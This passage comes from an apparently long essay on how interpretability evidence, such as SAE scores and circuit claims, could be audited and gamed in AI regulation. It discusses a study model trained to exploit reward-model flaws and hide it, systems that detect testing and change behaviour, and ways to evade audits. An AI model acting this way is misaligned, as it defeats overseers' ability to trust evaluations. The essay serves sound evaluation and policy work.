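One reply to these results is that researchers have been steering with the wrong latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. This is a large improvement on the SAE scores in the table, and it shows that a poor result for one latent does not establish what the dictionary can do. The paper's subtitle states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but its abstract more modestly calls the work a partial rebuttal. In the original AxBench results, LoRA was well behind prompting.

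Supervised selection also loses some of the appeal of SAEs. Wu and colleagues point out that difference in means and linear probes need someone to name the concept and collect examples of it first. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it might reveal a concept nobody had thought to test.

This happened twice in the probing study. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a single latent could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to discover that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they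 disagreed with the official label on 25% of them.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could also detect both problems with ordinary logistic regression, for example by checking which tokens in a large body of text activated the classifier most. But they found the problems with an SAE first, and its latents came with ready-made descriptions. An SAE can also separate patterns that a single probe would combine. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the ordinary probe did.

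Researchers have also had promising results using SAEs to remove a bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when they had few labelled examples. Each study examined one case in detail, and some used stronger baselines than others.

Probing may also be an unfair test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. But Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAE designs recovered few of the true features in artificial data, so the dictionaries themselves may be at fault. We cannot tell from probing results which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who claims its SAE is useful for discovery should support the claim with discoveries people have made with it, because accuracy at detecting a known concept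 does not measure how well the SAE helps people find new ones.

### Task benchmarks that fail their own tests

Chanin audited six of the SAEBench evaluations and found that some task scores are worse guides than reconstruction figures, so a regulator who asked for a task score instead might be less well informed.

SCR and TPP did worst. For SCR, researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. They then ablate the N latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If the ablation raises its accuracy on that data from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 90%, the ablation has closed half the gap and SCR is 0.5. For TPP, researchers train a classifier for each of several professions and ablate the N latents that matter most to one classifier. If that classifier's accuracy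 falls by 20 percentage points and the others' accuracy falls by an average of five, TPP is 0.15.

A good measure should generally rise as an SAE learns. When Chanin followed four SAEs through training, SCR and TPP both fell at N = 500. SCR also fell for two of the four at the standard setting of N = 10.

Because the synthetic model's features were known, Chanin could construct a perfect dictionary, whose latents had exactly the right directions and were active at exactly the right times. On SCR at the standard setting, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Among the SAEs, SCR at this setting still had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely their latents matched the true features. With N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with closer matches tended to get lower scores. For TPP at N = 10 the correlation was −0.03.

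Chanin recommends that nobody use either metric to evaluate SAEs. This removes two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came first.

Other tests failed to detect a broken decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but had another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE was useless for reconstructing activations or editing facts. Its auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and its sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, because both tests use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR and TPP dropped to about zero, so a metric can detect one kind of broken SAE and still rank working ones badly.

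The metrics agreed only when the SAEs were very different. Among four SAEs that differed in design and sparsity, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design it was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. On nine metrics or settings, a different variant ranked first in each of three training runs. Most research papers compare SAEs that are about as similar as these variants, so a developer with several metrics could probably find one that favoured its own SAE.

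The most reliable evaluation was a newer version of sparse probing. It uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni's team collected, compared with five in the original SAEBench version, and tunes each probe more carefully. Chanin takes its reliability as a sign that more datasets and better probes could fix some of the other metrics. But even this version had trouble telling similar SAEs apart, and the comparison with true features relied mainly on one artificial model.

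### What 20 seeds can buy

Chanin also scored one unchanged SAE five times on each evaluation, with a different random seed each time. With N = 50, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Suppose a developer runs this evaluation 20 times and reports the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.867 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would report about

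0.094 + 1.867 × 0.021 = 0.133.

Choosing the best of 20 raises the score by 42% without changing the SAE. The size of this gain is uncertain because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Chanin's 95% range for the standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which puts the gain in score between about 0.02 and 0.11.

Chanin calculates that two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least 0.083 on this metric for the difference to be statistically reliable. The gain here is 0.039, so it could be noise, but a reader who saw only "TPP 0.133" would not know that.

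The same trick achieves much less on steadier metrics:

| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.189 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.846 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.804 |

The developer could use the same 20 runs honestly by reporting their average. The standard error of the average would be 0.021/√20, or about 0.005, which is small enough for the average to be useful. Averaging would remove the effect of lucky seeds, but TPP would still fail to track the quality of a dictionary.

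### Proxy tasks

Despite these problems, many researchers want to judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on tasks. Neel Nanda, who worked on SAEBench, the probing study and DeepMind's test, made the case with Google DeepMind colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They propose that researchers start from a real safety goal, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge their methods by progress on that task. If the goal is to catch models that deceive their users, for example, the task might be to detect deception in a model trained to deceive. The method can be anything that works, including a prompt or a linear probe.

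Testing on real tasks has a clear advantage over reconstruction and auto-interpretability scores, because a task has an answer that someone can check. It also forces a comparison with simple methods, so nobody can claim success at detecting harmful requests if a simpler classifier does it better.

The objection is that a proxy task, like a score, can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Researchers keep the methods that do well on a task, and after enough rounds they may be selecting for quirks of the dataset. These quirks can have a large effect. In the dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a method could reach an AUC of 0.82 by looking at punctuation. A developer who tuned a detector on this dataset might get excellent results from a detector that fails when someone deletes the final full stop.

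Changing the tasks regularly and testing methods on data that nobody used for tuning would slow this drift. A developer could still choose a task that suits its method, and this freedom matters more in a filing than in research.

### Blind audits

A blind audit removes some of that freedom. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second team has to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can check the answer because it planted the behaviour.

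In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that rate its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, and all three had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

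The successful teams used SAEs, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data. Their success therefore shows that auditors benefit from more access, but it is only weak evidence of how much the SAEs contributed. An organiser could measure the SAEs' contribution by giving some teams the same access without the SAEs and comparing how often each group succeeds.

Such a comparison is harder to game than a fixed benchmark. The developer cannot tune its SAE to a behaviour it does not know, and a description that only sounds convincing will not help an auditor identify that behaviour. It is also hard for the developer to report only its best attempt if somebody else runs the audit and records every attempt. These protections disappear if the developer is the one who plants the behaviour, or if it learns from earlier audits what kind of behaviour to expect.

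Audits are expensive, though, and a small number of them gives uncertain results. Suppose auditors with the SAE succeed on 14 of 20 models and comparable auditors without it succeed on 8 of 20. Even if the SAE made no difference, its users would have a lead at least this large about 5.5% of the time by chance, so forty audits by skilled teams would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

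The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, and an SAE that picks up those traces might miss a behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training. An audit result is most convincing when the organisers planted behaviours in several ways and the method finds them in each case.

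## Writing a rule that asks for interpretability evidence

The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice allow for interpretability evidence, but neither requires a developer to reach a certain interpretability score, so a regulator who wants such evidence can still decide what form it should take. A score alone is a poor choice if the developer picks the settings used to compute it, but it is more useful if an auditor has chosen both the settings and the test items.

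### What European law requires

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require technical documentation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) identifies three passages where interpretability evidence could be relevant. The documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. Anyone subject to certain automated decisions has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of these passages specifies a method or a number. A provider might try to satisfy them with a circuit or an ordinary description of how it built the system.

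The Act sets separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Companies can comply with these duties by following the Code, which is voluntary. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's enforcement actions start from 2 August 2026 and may include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

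The chapter gives eight examples of ways to evaluate a model, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps a human user. None is an interpretability method, though companies may use methods not on the list. But the chapter names a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, and it requires companies to give evaluators access to a model's activations where appropriate.

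A company that relied on an interpretability score would probably have to disclose more than the invented developer did. Under the Code, its report to the regulator must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. The Code's examples of good practice include large samples, controls for spurious correlations and repeated runs under different conditions. These provisions would cover an SAE or circuit test if the regulator counted it as a model evaluation, a term the Code defines broadly.

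The Code does attach a consequence to capability scores. A company may skip outside evaluation of a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A company therefore benefits from low scores on these benchmarks, whereas it would benefit from high scores under an interpretability threshold.

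Researchers have proposed numerical requirements for interpretability evidence, but these mostly concern how stable a result is. Mahale proposes that regulators accept a claim about a circuit only if enough defensible analyses agree on it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* sets minimum values for the repeatability of auto-interpretability scores. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating the maximum confidence that each kind of safety evidence can support, but leaves the calculation for interpretability findings to future work. None of these proposals sets a minimum auto-interpretability or faithfulness score.

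### What changes when someone files a score

When researchers publish a score for an open model, rivals can rerun the test and have good reason to. A filing usually concerns a model that only the developer can run, and the reader may see a single score with nothing to compare it to. The developer picks the metric, settings, layer, latents and run, and benefits from a high score.

If the developer can choose among four metrics, four bodies of text, 30 layers and three ways of sampling latents, it has 4 × 4 × 30 × 3 = 1,440 figures to choose from and could defend any one of them. Repeating runs would give it even more.

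The developer also controls the model. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this position with that of Volkswagen before 2015, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues put around their text classifier likewise detected when the classifier was being tested and changed its output.

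### Two analysts, one model, different claims

A filing can also be unreliable when nobody is trying to inflate anything. Mahale measured how often two competent analysts would file different claims about the same model if they used the same software with different settings.

The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and it varied seven choices:

- the rule for finding the circuit (seven options);
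- the ablation (seven);
- the altered prompts that five of those ablations draw on (four);
- the metric (four);
- the threshold for accepting a circuit (three);
- the wording of the prompts (two);
- the random seed that selects the prompts (five).

Every option came from a published implementation. The options gave 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

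One of the seven rules for finding circuits crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim of the kind a provider might file. The main version of the claim classified the circuit by location (mostly in early, middle or late layers) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possible claims.

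The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1),

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c. If six of ten analysts report "early layers" and four report "late layers", then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 53%.

In the study, F was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. These claims contradict each other, and a developer could have filed either one using published methods.

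Mahale then held some of the choices fixed to see whether the claims would settle down.

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Claim mentions only the layers | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, claim mentions only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

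Standardising any one of the seven choices did little to reduce disagreement. Circuit size mattered far more. The threshold rule determined it, so it was not one of the seven choices, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. A rule that fixed circuit size would therefore remove more disagreement than one that fixed the metric.

The 27.5% figure understates the disagreement because it includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. Those circuits all led to the same claim as others of their size, but so did random sets of that many edges, since a set that large touches every component in the model. Among circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, Mahale's figures imply that about 45% of same-size pairs disagreed.

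### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues had argued that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. If that were true here, the conflicting claims might describe one mechanism in different words. The median pair of Mahale's circuits shared only 4% of their edges. To compare the circuits' function, Mahale checked whether two circuits got the same prompts right.

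They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but some agreement is bound to happen by chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 overall and no more than 0.047 at any circuit size, and concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

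This answer is weaker than it looks from the figure. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits that small got about half the prompts right. Comparing how two circuits do a task means little when neither does it well. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends almost entirely on whether they fail on the same few prompts. Two circuits could share the mechanism that produces the correct answers and still make unrelated mistakes. Makou and colleagues also tested what the differing edges contributed, but Mahale's study has no equivalent test.

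For a filing, though, the contradiction is a problem under either explanation. A regulator who receives "early layers" from one analyst and "late layers" from another cannot use the circuit's location. Whether that matters depends on the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that when evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should check whether the same action is justified under each. The contradiction does no harm if the regulator would approve the model wherever the circuit lies, but it could matter a great deal if the developer's monitor reads only late layers.

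The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared, and nobody knows whether larger models would give more or less consistent claims. The pool of circuits was also unbalanced because nearly every circuit passed the comprehensiveness metric, one of four used. That metric supplied 52% of the final pool, rather than the 25% expected from an even split.

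### A test based on agreement

Mahale's proposed rule, filability, uses the share of specifications that give the most common claim. A claim is filable at a tolerance of 20% if at least 80% of specifications agree on it. The main claim fails because 41.1% agree on it. Mahale also tried coarser and finer claims, in versions for a human overseer and for a person affected by a decision. All six versions failed. The highest agreement was 72.9%, for a claim with only two possible values.

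The rule spares the regulator from deciding which ablation or metric is right. The filer lists the choices a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The filer then reports how many of the resulting analyses agree.

But the developer can game this figure too if it writes the list of specifications. Suppose six of ten specifications agree, or 60%. The developer adds 20 more random seeds to one of the six, and each gives the same claim. Now 26 of 30 agree, or 87%, and the claim passes although nobody has learned anything. The developer could also make the claim vaguer, since a program that reports "the circuit involves several layers" will nearly always give the same result. A standards body should therefore write both the list and the program. It would also have to keep the list short for large models, because Mahale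 needed 1,320 searches on a model that is tiny by current standards.

### Reporting rules for auto-interpretability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for auto-interpretability scores. A paper should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions;
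- at least one measure of stability.

For the last item, they recommend repeating the test on several random draws and checking two thresholds. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the top-scoring latents from two draws should overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. By the first threshold, none of the four metrics they studied was stable across draws on either of their models. They also reject the easier check of whether the descriptions stay similar, because similarity remained high even when the scores changed.

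A regulator could adopt this list almost as it stands, adding only the judge model. Van der Ben and colleagues held the judge fixed throughout their experiments, but earlier work suggests that it also affects scores. The second item deserves particular attention because the number of latents they could score on Apertus-8B fell by 51% when they required exactly ten activating examples per latent. An average over the remaining latents may not represent the dictionary.

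In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best result that any rule can reach on the same test items without reading the descriptions. Chen counts a score as evidence about the descriptions only if it beats that result and falls to or below it when the descriptions are shuffled.

An auditor can calculate part of this before running any judge. In a fuzzing test, the balanced accuracy of a rule that looks only at the marks cannot exceed

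½(1 + TV),

where TV measures how differently the marks are distributed in activating and non-activating passages. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose 90% of activating passages have one or two marks and the rest have more, while only 10% of the others have one or two. If nothing else about the marks differs, TV is 0.8, and a rule that just counts marks can reach 0.90. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, no such rule can beat 0.5. Chen proposes drawing the marks for non-activating passages from the pattern seen in activating ones, but has not yet built a test set this way. Passages should also start at random points, so that the strongest activation is not always in the middle.

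### A threshold, a disclosure or an audit

A rule can set a score to reach, require the developer to disclose its whole procedure, or have an outside auditor choose and run the tests.

| Design | Comparability | Cost | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | High, if the rule fixes every setting | Low | Low |
| Disclosure of the whole procedure | Low, since developers use different settings | Moderate for the developer, high for the reader | Moderate, since unreported runs stay hidden |
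| Tests by an outside auditor | High, if auditors share a protocol | High | High, while the test items stay secret |

The best argument for a threshold is that a flawed number may be better than none. Without a threshold, a developer can satisfy a vague duty to "understand" its model with a few attractive examples, and no official can show that it has fallen short. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes a similar case for safety benchmarks. It calls dismissing them as worthless an overcorrection, and points out that adversarial testing has found real vulnerabilities and led to improvements. An interpretability score could be useful in the same limited way. If a developer's reconstruction loss doubled from one release to the next under identical settings, the regulator would have reason to ask why, even if nobody knew what level was safe.

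That argument supports collecting the number, but a pass mark adds a new problem. Suppose the rule requires an auto-interpretability score of 0.80 and the developer's SAE averages 0.795. With the variation between seeds that Chanin measured, a standard deviation of 0.004, a single run has about an 11% chance of passing. If the developer makes 20 runs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.894²⁰, or 89%. Although the noise is small, a developer just below the pass mark can therefore probably pass by repeating the run. Changing the text or the sample of latents could move the score much further.

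Nobody has shown how much a score of 0.80 would improve safety either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity. It proposes that an assessor justify the evidence required for each claim by how severe and reversible an error would be. It also warns against averaging results into one score, since strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another.

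Disclosure suits a field whose methods change every few months. A rule that required today's metrics might make developers keep reporting SAE scores after everyone else had stopped using them, while a rule that required developers to disclose their procedure would apply to any later method. Disclosure also lets outsiders find errors that neither the developer nor the regulator suspected. Chen could examine the fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia only because the site had stored the passages and the judges' answers.

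The essay in Issues in Science and Technology likewise favours specifying a procedure rather than a number. It proposes that rules set out who takes part in a decision and what would count as evidence of failure, and that regulators use several measures that constrain one another, as detection and sensitivity scores do. But a long disclosure can bury the important figure, which readers then need time and skill to find. Above all, nobody outside the company can see a run that the company left out.

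An outside auditor can see those runs, or repeat the test so that they aren't needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The Code of Practice already contains several of the necessary rules. Outside evaluators must be financially independent of the company, and under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test inputs, which helps keep those inputs secret for the next audit.

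The access an auditor needs depends on the score. An auditor can compute an auto-interpretability score by reading activations, but must also change them while the model runs to measure loss recovered or faithfulness. Some auditors receive what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls gray-box access, such as logits and written reasoning but not the full weights, which may not be enough.

Audits are also expensive, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has an incentive to please the developer. Replacing the developer with an auditor removes the motive to choose a flattering setting, but it doesn't remove the variation that Mahale measured. Two honest auditors could still file contradictory claims unless they follow a common protocol.

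These considerations favour a mixed rule. Every developer that cites interpretability evidence should disclose its procedure and results in a standard form. An auditor should rerun the tests when a release decision or a safety measure depends on them. Pass marks are easiest to justify for the controls, such as a requirement that a score clearly beat a null model, because that requirement means the same thing whatever the metric's scale.

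The rule should also include a sunset clause. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology recommends such clauses, which make a benchmark invalid unless somebody confirms that it still tracks its goal. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between leading systems, and scores that rise while real-world results do not.

### The disclosure rewritten

The invented developer originally reported "Loss recovered 97%, auto-interpretability 0.84, circuit faithfulness 0.90." A stronger version starts with the claim the figures are meant to support. All the values are invented, though most match those in the fuller versions above.

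> We claim that our SAE helps the monitor on the released model flag harmful requests. Before scoring, we lodged our settings with the auditor: layer 12, 16,384 latents, an L0 of 60, and detection scoring on 14 passages for each of 1,000 latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary. The text, models and prompts are attached. Loss on held-out web text was 3.0 for the unmodified model, 3.2 with reconstructions and 10.0 with zeros. Across all 20 runs, the auto-interpretability score averaged 0.839 and ranged from 0.832 to 0.846. The same procedure on 20 copies of the model with random weights matched in scale gave an average of 0.79 and a high of 0.82. The best rule that ignores the descriptions scored 0.69, and shuffled descriptions scored 0.67. The refusal circuit's faithfulness was 0.90 with mean ablation and 0.65 with resample ablation, and 41 of 60 specifications set by the auditor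 place the circuit mainly in late layers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the SAE caught 90% of the harmful requests in our test set and a linear probe caught 93%. In the same test on 500 harmful requests chosen by the auditor, the SAE caught 71% and the linear probe caught 84%.

Requiring a developer to state its settings in advance stops it from changing them after seeing the official scores, but it can still try hundreds of settings in private and submit the best. The auditor can limit this by changing one setting afterwards, such as the body of text, and by choosing the random seeds only after the developer has committed to its settings, so that the developer gains nothing by searching for lucky seeds.

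Reporting all 20 runs removes the advantage of picking the highest score, and the narrow range shows that luck played little part in this one. The auditor still has to trust that there were only 20 runs, unless they took place on a system that logs every attempt. The same principle applies to the circuit's location. Only 68% of the specifications put the circuit in late layers, so the developer's claim would fail Mahale's test even at the loosest tolerance.

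The random-weight copies protect against favourable settings as well as against mistaking structure in the text for learning. If an easy set of passages raises every network's score by 0.05, including the null scores, the gap between 0.839 and 0.79 stays the same. The developer could still widen the gap by choosing a weak null model, so the rule or the auditor should specify which null model to use.

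The figure of 0.69 exposes items that give away the answer, but it covers only the rules that somebody thought to try. The result with shuffled descriptions helps detect other cues, because a judge relying on one would keep its high score after the shuffle. Neither control would catch descriptions that the developer had tuned to score well with this particular judge. The auditor could test for that with a different judge and with measures that were not used in the tuning.

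The linear probe beats the SAE on both sets, so the 0.84 gives the regulator no reason to rely on the SAE for this task, however carefully it was measured. The filer could have hidden this by choosing a weaker baseline, so the auditor should be free to add others.

Testing on the auditor's requests also exposes a drop in performance that the developer's own set hid. The SAE caught 90% of harmful requests on familiar data and 71% on new data. With 500 requests, the 95% margin of error on the lower figure is about four percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. The developer may have tuned its detector to the test set, or its own requests may have been easier. Test data can also leak by accident. Chen found that delphi, a widely used open-source scoring tool, had shown ten of the 50 test examples for each latent to the model that wrote the description.

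### Routes that stay open

None of these items proves that the auditor tested the model the public will use. The developer can file a digital fingerprint of the weights, and the auditor can compare it with the deployed copy. But a matching fingerprint would not expose a model built to behave differently when tested, like the wrapped classifier of Hsia and colleagues. Activations altered by an ablation look unusual, so a developer could in principle train a detector for them. An auditor could make this harder by keeping the exact ablation secret and checking some results with ordinary prompts mixed into normal traffic.

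The developer also decides what to claim. It can file excellent evidence about refusals, with every figure sound, and say nothing about deception. A regulator can prevent this only by naming the behaviours it wants evidence on and asking what share of the model the developer examined.

Claims that something is absent need the most caution. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved question, even for models with public weights. Until that changes, a rule should not let a developer replace behavioral tests with an interpretability score.
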